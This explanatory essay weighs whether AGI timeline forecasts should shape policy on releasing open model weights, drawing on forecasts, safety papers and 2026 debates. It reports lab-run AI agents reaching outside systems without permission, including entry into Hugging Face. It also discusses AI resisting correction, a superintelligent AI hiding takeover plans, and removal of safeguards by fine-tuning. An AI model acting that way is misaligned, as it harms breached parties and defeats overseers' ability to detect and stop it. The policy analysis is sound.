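# Whether Beliefs about AGI Timelines Should Determine Policy on Releasing Model Weights

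## What are AGI timelines and open weights, and how might one bear on the other?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though researchers disagree about the threshold. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach it. Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers choose whether to publish weights, and governments can set rules for that choice.

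Whether how soon someone expects AGI should affect their view on releasing model weights depends on what a release does and what exactly they are forecasting. People often assume that someone who expects AGI within a few years should oppose the release of advanced models, and that someone who expects it decades from now can welcome it.

### What a release gives away

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how much each part of the input affects the model's answer, and they hold what the model learned in training. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers produce them. A developer first trains the model on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly scraped from the internet, so that it picks up grammar and broad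 knowledge. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of good examples to make up for the poor quality of the scraped text. In the next stage, which the paper calls alignment, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the result of this training without paying for it.

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines, without an account or monitoring. They can also copy the model, share it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves.

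With hosted access, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers, where users send requests and receive answers. The developer can then log or block requests, close accounts, or quickly replace the model. A company may offer both hosted access and open weights. In October 2026, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced a new model that customers could use immediately through the company's own services, and promised the full weights by November 4. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, on November 5.

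People who are allowed to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. No single consumer machine can realistically run a model that large, but a company, university or government with a server cluster can.

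"Open weights" and "open-source AI" mean different things, though the press often treats them as synonyms. In ordinary software, open source means that outsiders can read the code, change it and share the result. For AI, the stricter usage also covers the training code and information about the training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many releases billed as open leave those parts out, so outsiders can modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Eiras and colleagues sort models into fully closed, semi-open and fully open for the same reason. The weights matter most for safety, since they are what a person needs to put the model to a new use.

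### Why a release is permanent

Once a model's weights are public, people can copy and repost them indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can update it for every user, but if the weights are already published, it can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch. Eiras and colleagues, who favour open release overall, count this inability to roll back or force an update as a drawback. Supporters and opponents of open release agree that the problem exists but disagree about how much it matters relative to the benefits.

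The safeguards are hardly more durable. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Özcan and colleagues judge that this takes little money or effort. A model that fills terabytes requires at least the hardware to load it, so whether the expense is small depends on the user's resources. Users can also jailbreak a model by finding prompts that get around its refusals. Jailbreaks work on hosted models too, but there the developer can watch for them and respond. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to show the change.

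Licences add little. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and people in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. They warn against taking comfort from this, because models are getting more capable and a harmful release would be noticed only after the fact. The warning is fair for future models but weaker for those already released, whose uneventful record is some evidence of safety.

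As of late 2026, Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth among all models, on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 long working sessions by real users. Its Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and the makers of the GLM series. Open models still trail the frontier, the most capable models in existence. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi took 93 days to match one closed American model on one index but scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on another.

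### What a timeline claims

A timeline is a probability distribution over many possible years, though people tend to quote it as a single year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, gives a good example in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His median, the date with even odds on either side, was therefore before 2030, yet he left a 20% chance that it would arrive after January 2035. The group's model had returned 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both figures because they seemed overconfident to him.

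A "short" timeline puts most of the probability of AGI arriving within the next few years. Someone with a long timeline can still worry about the near future, because a median of 2045 is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030.

Current AGI forecasts vary widely. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts'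 median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The headline year of 2050 is easy to misread, because it sets aside the cases where AGI never comes this century. Multiply through by the 80% and the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40%, and by 2039 about 20%. (This is rough. Medians taken across different people do not multiply exactly.)

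The AI Futures Project is at the other end. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, less than three months after the previous set. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose a research staff made up only of AIs over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is what the group means by AGI.

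Definitions do not explain the gap. Beating the top experts is a higher bar than beating the 90th percentile, yet the group with the higher bar has the earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute does add conditions on cost and commercial availability, and its question depends on a panel's agreement, which could come some time after the bar is met. These differences don't look large enough to account for two decades. Part of the gap comes from Lifland and colleagues' assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a serious pause would push their dates back without proving them wrong.

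The two groups differ mostly in how they read the evidence, but one also has newer evidence. The biggest cause of the November revision was a study by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, using internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

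METR then guessed that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They projected forward from the 1.7 figure in several ways and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

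So a large revision depends on one company's data and on a share that METR itself presented as a guess. The public version of the METR report also leaves out the evidence for an important claim, that growth in training compute cannot explain the acceleration. The forecast may still be right, but it is less certain than a date in 2027 suggests. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

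Other close observers changed their timelines less, or dispute the forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks that some people are overreacting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks, and that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work, according to records from inside OpenAI and Google. He says this gap widened between June and October 2026.

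Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate, at least over short spans. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, panellists expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person between three and four hours. METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Still, forecasting the next year and a half of benchmarks is a different skill from forecasting the last stretch to AGI.

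Forecasters also change their timelines often, and not always in the same direction, but published weights stay public after the forecasts change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that only one of the public forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who made a revision between January and April 2026 did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in the November revision.

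### Arrival, takeoff and danger

A forecast of when AGI will arrive leaves open the takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves afterwards. One person could expect AGI in 2028 and then a decade of gradual improvement, while another expects it in 2045 and systems far beyond any human within months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement driven by AI itself, at about 50% once AI can do all tasks. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the survey's exact numbers, but near-even odds from people who were all asked to suppose that such AI had arrived show that the date does not settle the speed.

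The AI Futures Project models arrival dates and takeoff speed separately. For the stretch from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Halstead randomly capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal odds for each option. In a quarter of the runs, he also imposed a minimum of six months to allow for bottlenecks that the model leaves out. The August update made very fast takeoffs less likely because it began to count the time a company needs to retrain its models with new methods, but it hardly changed the arrival dates.

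A third question is how dangerous a particular model is, and the answer doesn't follow from AGI timelines or from whether the model's weights are open. Danger depends on what the model can do, who can get hold of it, and what they could already do without it. General skill is a poor guide. In the results that IT之家 lists, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of practical work in a computer terminal, 65.7% to 58.2%. But it scores lower than Astra on two cybersecurity tests, with 74.7 to Astra's 100 on ExploitBench and 20.7 to 42.4 on ExploitGym. A ranking by overall ability would hide that difference, which is the one that matters to someone worried about hacking. Open-weight models also vary greatly in size. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were around 400 times larger than others.

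Eiras and colleagues divide AI's future into stages without assigning dates to them. Their "long term" begins whenever a technical advance makes AI dramatically more capable.

### How a timeline could matter to release

A belief about when AGI will arrive might still properly influence a decision about releasing weights in three ways. First, it affects how dangerous we should expect released models to be. If AGI is close, the models considered for release over the next few years may be AGI or something near it, which is unlikely if AGI is far off. Second, release may itself change the timeline, by giving other developers a strong model to build on or by reducing the revenue that pays for the next one. Third, the timeline affects how long society has to prepare before very capable weights are available to everyone, for example by repairing vulnerable software or building defences against engineered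 diseases. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast would expect to have perhaps a year or two for that work, while someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median would expect more than twenty.

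## Does expecting AGI soon justify withholding weights?

People made a safety case against openness years before anyone had a capable language model to publish. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers launched OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and promised to share its work with everyone. Altman expected its software to surpass human intelligence eventually. He thought spreading it widely was the safest course, because many AIs used by many people could contain the occasional bad actor. Less than a week later Scott Alexander published a long reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex.

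### The first arguments for withholding

Alexander pictured a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and a careless one, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so the careless developer wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join the careful side and give it a lead. But if the careful developer publishes its designs, even the least careful person in the world can download them, skip the tests and switch the system on.

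This ends in disaster only if two more things are true. The first is a "hard takeoff", an idea Alexander took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in very little time. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and begun building a ring around the sun. Giving everyone their own AI would then achieve little, because almost no time would pass between the first useful AI and one that nobody can direct. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control. It might pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist correction, and its makers might learn little about the superhuman version by testing the cow-level one.

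His evidence for a hard takeoff came largely from biology. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, so the distance from middling to formidable intelligence may be short. This is only a suggestive analogy. Language models have so far improved over years, with huge increases in spending, which doesn't look much like a hard takeoff. Nobody knows whether this pattern will hold once AI does most AI research.

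Alexander's argument depends on how quickly AI passes human level and how hard it is to control, not on when it arrives. He conceded that OpenAI's plan would make sense if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it and proved easy to control. By this reasoning, publishing in the late 2060s would be reckless if a hard takeoff came in 2070, but there would be a good case for openness if AGI arrived in 2028 and progress after that was slow and manageable.

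OpenAI's founders discussed the essay within weeks. On January 2, 2016, Musk received an email that linked to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. The sender was Demis Hassabis, head of the rival lab DeepMind, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, replied within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, includes the thread.

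Sutskever began by restating Alexander's argument that if AI took off suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an enormous amount of hardware build an unsafe one. He then wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

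OpenAI (2024) published the exchange that March, after Musk had sued it, as evidence that he had never expected the company to open-source AGI. The main text of OpenAI's post quotes the remark about getting closer but omits the preceding sentence on hard takeoff, which makes nearness itself look like the reason for secrecy. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, reproduced both sentences. Together, they give a hard takeoff and the difficulty of building safe AI as the reasons for secrecy, while nearness only determines when it should start. Someone who expected a slow takeoff would not have this reason to withhold, however close AGI was.

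The founders had also planned from the start to withhold some technology. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. By April 2023 Sutskever was also linking secrecy to what models could do. In *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a Stanford eCorner clip from a talk, he grants that openness keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to open-source powerful future models. He thought the models available then were not yet that capable.

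### The argument in five premises

The current version of the argument is about weights rather than research findings. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. AGI-level systems will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Weights released under today's policies will include such systems, or will materially help someone to build them.
3. Nobody can undo a release, and users can remove the safeguards.
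4. A release adds more harm than benefit, even after allowing for substitutes such as a rival's model or a stolen one.
5. Withheld systems are safer in their owners' hands.

If all five are true, developers should keep the weights of such systems private, and governments have grounds for requiring it.

An AGI timeline directly supports only the first premise. Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can disagree about whether companies will publish it, whether safeguards can survive, whether attackers or defenders gain more, and whether a company can control the system it keeps. A short timeline leaves less time to build defences, which makes harm from a release more likely, but this matters only to someone who already thinks the release would help attackers.

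Some invented numbers show how much work the date can do. Suppose that someone gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them all as independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. If that person becomes certain that AGI is near, the figure rises to only 41%. If they instead cut the chance of AGI within a few years to 20%, it falls to about 8%. A long timeline can therefore sink the argument, but a short one cannot rescue it from doubts about the other four premises. (These are the odds that this one argument is sound. Withholding could still be right for some other reason, and a small chance of catastrophe may be enough to justify it.)

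A model also doesn't have to be AGI to be dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has as much reason to withhold such a model as someone who expects it in 2028.

### Will released weights be AGI, or help someone build it?

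Özcan and colleagues reviewed practice across developers and several jurisdictions and found no widely adopted rule for when or how to release advanced models openly, so no common standard would stop a company from publishing a very capable one. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander estimated that the best open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed models. If that gap and current release practices both last, open-weight AGI would follow closed AGI within a year.

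Developers who release weights now may not keep doing so. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post about bioweapons and open models, suggests that large companies and governments will probably not want to publish models that greatly speed up AI research. It allows for exceptions, since a company can profit when something its customers use alongside its own product becomes free. A chip maker, for example, sells more chips if the models that run on them are free.

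This is an odd objection to withholding weights. It predicts that people will keep the most dangerous weights private because they are dangerous, which is what supporters of withholding recommend. The prediction may be a good reason for campaigners to spend their time on something else, and the post uses it that way, but it is no reason to think that publishing those weights would be safe.

The other possibility is that released weights fall short of AGI but help someone build it. Alexander has changed his mind about this risk. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, he explains that he and other early critics of OpenAI did not yet know about compute, training or scaling, and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Under that assumption, anyone with an open model could have become a frontier laboratory. He writes that people who download a model today can use it but cannot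 improve on it, which he finds less frightening. He now calls himself neutral on open weights and would rather wait for a first, smaller disaster than fight for a ban.

OpenAI's early emails support his account of what people believed at the time. Sutskever's message did describe an unscrupulous builder with an enormous amount of hardware. But seven weeks later he told Musk that the main obstacle to AI was a lack of key ideas, and that massive computer clusters mattered less. In early 2017 OpenAI concluded that AGI would require vast quantities of compute and billions of dollars a year. That July, Sutskever wrote in another published email that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he still thought less than $10 billion might eventually be enough.

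As evidence of compute's importance, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and note that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of that spending, but not the machines needed to make a better model.

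Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, could weaken this reply. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot make them equal or superior. A developer that wants to pass the frontier therefore still needs the compute. Developers also distil closed models by collecting their answers, so keeping weights private does not prevent distillation, although it gives the owner a chance to notice.

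Automated research is a more serious problem for Alexander's reply. If a published model can do AI research, anyone who downloads it can use it to develop better models. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if the whole effort sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. But the copies and their experiments all need chips, and most of those who could run 10,000 copies already own data centres. Automated research would therefore help rival companies and governments long before it helped a hobbyist, unless it led to ways of training strong models on far less hardware.

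The 2025 post on bioweapons predicts that releases will become harmful once models make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times faster. METR guesses that AI has made Anthropic's pace of improvement about 1.7 times as fast, which suggests that the best closed models may already be near that level. The comparison is loose because METR measured test scores rather than algorithmic progress, and Anthropic's staff have far more compute than almost anyone who would download a model.

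Alexander's point holds for most people who download a model, but not for a rich laboratory or a government, which can supply the missing compute. It also offers little reassurance if the released model is already AGI, since a criminal would not need to improve it to do harm.

### Can a developer make a release safe?

The claim that release is permanent and safeguards removable is the best supported of the five. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, describes thousands of models on Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but according to Casper, a fairly short run of hostile fine-tuning still defeats current techniques. Filtering out virology data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, according to a guess in the 2025 post on bioweapons. A determined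 terrorist could train the model on the missing material, but that would be more trouble and might produce a worse model.

Amodei is somewhat more hopeful. He points to recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer, and he wants tests before release to determine whether a particular model's risks can be reduced. Even if the method works, the developer could not recall a released model if the tests missed something. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off access to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that an open-weight model cannot have such a switch.

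A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year, but publishing them is irreversible. That permanence does no harm by itself, since a weak model's weights also stay public forever and nobody minds. But the less sure someone is about what a model can do or how soon AGI will come, the more valuable it is to keep the choice open. That value has to be weighed against whatever people lose by waiting.

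### Does release do more harm than good?

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about this question. In July, dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against federal restrictions on open-weight AI. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

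Amodei didn't sign the letter. He agreed that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he denied wanting a ban. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even if everything went well.

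Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers also have the advantage against critical infrastructure. A web browser receives frequent updates, so an AI that finds software flaws can help the browser's makers fix them. A power grid or water plant may run the same unpatched software for decades, because operators cannot stop the system or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The paper's general rule is to spread dual-use technology widely when it favours defence, and to restrict it when it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can judge open weights as a whole by that rule, because the same model may favour defenders of browsers and attackers of water plants.

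The 2025 post on bioweapons is unusual in giving a numerical estimate of the harm. It estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models stayed closed behind good safeguards. Most of that comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the post puts the added chance of a comparable pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires a probability nearer 0.3%, a deadlier disease, or deaths from other attacks. The post values a life at $1 million to $10 million, so it puts the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion.

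The post still concludes that releasing these models probably does more good than harm. It puts the chance that AI systems take over from people at roughly 30%, and argues that open weights reduce this risk by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Even a modest reduction could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. However, the post does not recommend release, because that would mean accepting those deaths for an uncertain benefit.

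The weak point in the post's argument is the benefit of publishing weights, which it leaves as a judgement. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If that is right, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones without much loss to safety research. The post answers that researchers do use some fairly large models and will increasingly use larger ones. It also concedes that publishing weights would have substantially less benefit if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

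Past attacks suggest that few terrorists could make use of such help. Alexander notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. But most of the danger lies in rare successes, which a median doesn't reflect. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

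A release also adds little harm if attackers can already download an equally capable model, so some people would base the rules on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. This makes it hard to justify asking a single company to withhold its weights while its rivals publish theirs, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that binds all of them.

Withholding a model's weights from the public can reduce the risk of bioweapons even if a rival government steals them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies cannot realistically protect their weights from the most capable governments. But a rival superpower that steals a model will probably keep it from terrorists, who are far more likely to make bioweapons, whereas publication gives the model to both.

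### Are withheld systems any safer?

The events of 2026 make it harder to trust laboratories with the models they keep private. AI agents run by the laboratories themselves reached outside systems without permission, and in the best-known case OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so it would be a mistake to think that the big companies have it under control and hobbyists are about to ruin everything.

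The owner of a withheld model can at least turn it off. Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model responsible, according to notes that Zvi reproduces. No one could do that with a published model running on thousands of private machines. The incident therefore counts against the claim that withheld models are safe, but it supports the weaker claim that they are safer than published ones.

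That advantage may not last. A company can shut down a misbehaving system only if it notices in time, and Alexander expects a superintelligent AI planning a takeover to hide its intentions until it is ready. Shutdown is therefore most reliable for systems much less capable than the ones the argument concerns.

Some of the worst dangers would also arise inside the laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a developer let a large population of AIs design their own successors at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". That could happen even if no weights were released. Short timelines make the argument for withholding weights more urgent, but they also make the developers who would keep them less reliable, because they have less time to learn how to control what they build.

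The owners of withheld weights might also misuse them deliberately. In 2015 Alexander was not very worried about this. He expected governments to break up any company that became too powerful, and thought that even rule by Google's founder would be a minor harm compared with extinction. In 2026 he takes the danger more seriously and sees open weights as one way for people to enter an AI-dominated economy as "free yeomen" rather than "corporate serfs". Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour withholding, warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could build a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

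Publishing weights would be only a partial remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as how good its models are. Even if everyone had the same AGI, the owner of a huge data centre could run vastly more copies of it than anyone else. Most downloaders lack the compute to become frontier laboratories, and for the same reason they could not match the power of one.

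### The strongest current cases for withholding

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, make withholding weights part of a national security plan. They want the great powers to deter one another from reckless AI projects, compete in areas such as chip production, and cooperate to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. They compare weights to a bioweapon recipe because anyone can exploit either indefinitely once it is public.

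Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as a model equal to an expert virologist. Scientists who need such a model could still use it through a hosted service after proving who they are, and the provider could cut them off for misuse. That preserves much of the benefit to research, though not the privacy or independence that come with having the weights. They intend the agreement to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, not as a permanent solution.

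A government could adopt this rule without any view on when AGI will arrive. The difficulty is deciding when a model has reached the rule's threshold. A strict reading would forbid publishing the weights of any system that already outscores experts on virology benchmarks. A looser reading would allow publication until there was evidence that the model can help someone through the laboratory work, which is harder to test. The agreement would also have to include China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues think self-interest could bring China in, as it did with earlier agreements on biological weapons, since no government gains when terrorists can make them.

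Zvi writes more bluntly that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, though he accepts that people can disagree about whether the danger is worth it. He expects open models to match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, within about a year. He thinks people will either have fixed enough vulnerable software by then or have to live with the damage, and that they will face the same choice with the next advance.

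Supporters of open weights often see them as a protection against surveillance and central control. Zvi replies that no government will tolerate private individuals with the power to cause national disasters. If dangerous weights are already public, the state can only control the people who might use them. He thinks that would mean extensive surveillance at best and authoritarian rule at worst, so withholding the model would have left everyone freer. This argument depends on a prediction about how governments would react, and he gives no evidence that they would stop at controlling the model if they could. It is still a serious reply to the view that only release protects liberty.

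An OpenAI employee who posts as roon claimed that nobody can consistently take AGI seriously and also favour open source. Zvi agreed with most of what roon meant but called this an overstatement. He thinks a person can expect AGI and still support open weights up to some level of capability, which they might set in absolute terms or by how far open models trail the best closed ones. But he thinks nobody can consistently support publishing AGI itself while caring about humanity's survival. He admits that the absolute level at which open models become too dangerous is higher than he expected.

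## Can someone expect AGI soon and favour open weights, or expect it late and oppose them?

Some people who expect AGI within a few years don't oppose releasing model weights, and some who think it is a long way off want limits now. Others do expect AGI soon and want developers to withhold weights, or expect it late or never and welcome publication, but if roon were right, everyone would fall into one of these two groups.

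### The expected pairings

Zvi takes near-term AGI seriously and wants frontier weights to stay private. He argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while also guaranteeing everyone the right to publish any open model, no matter what the government learns about that model. He tells people who demand both to "pick at most one".

Campaigners against open weights seem to be rarer than their opponents suppose. In his August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that some supporters of open weights suspect AI safety advocates of leading the other side. He calls this a reasonable inference, but says that most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral and that he knows of none that makes the issue a centrepiece of its activism. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open weights, which they treat as collateral damage. (He admits that he may have missed some.)

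Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known person who expects AGI late and favours openness. He has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence and that developers should publish their models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, favour a similar policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop the technology spreading. One of their reasons, that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands, would still apply if AGI were two years away, so even their argument depends only partly on a long timeline.

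People who hold this position often also demand better evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Regulators would have to show a minimum level of confidence in their estimates of harm. This standard is sensible for fraud or ordinary hacking, where evidence accumulates quickly, but it works much less well for an engineered pandemic, because there might be no convincing evidence until the pandemic has begun.

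### Expecting AGI soon without worrying about open models

Someone can expect AGI very soon and think that open models will be too far behind to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, defended roughly this view in 2025 in the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a post that criticised such scenarios for leaving out open models. The scenario put superintelligence about three years away. The post's author asked how the world would get through those years without an engineered virus if AI was already approaching expert-level virology and anyone could download open models.

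Kokotajlo replied that open models would not be able to make such a virus on their own before the end of 2027, and that few groups wanted one. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. After 2027, he expected events to move too fast for open models to catch up. A small laboratory might release an open model in 2028 as capable as the best model of February 2027, but by then an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, it would probably find any terrorists using the open model. He added that he wasn't confident in this.

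He acknowledged that his answer depends on takeoff speed. If AI improves gradually after reaching human level, a model one year behind the frontier is still powerful, and there is no superhuman AI to contain it. The post made a related point about the version of *AI 2027* in which people slow development down. This might make the leading systems easier to control, but it would also give terrorists more time to use open models before superintelligent protection arrived.

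Kokotajlo's answer also requires someone to command an army of superintelligences with access to everybody's data, which is the outcome many supporters of open weights want to avoid.

### The case against leaving AGI to a few owners

The argument about concentrated power becomes more urgent as AGI gets closer. A company that owned the only system able to do most cognitive work could outcompete almost anyone, and a government that controlled the company would need far fewer people to cooperate with it. If AGI arrives in 2028, the handful of companies already in front will probably own it, and there will be little time to pass laws that constrain them. By 2060, societies might have better institutions or more competitors.

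Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in 2023 that if AI became powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, restricting it to a few companies could create a disastrous imbalance of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article from *MIT Technology Review*.

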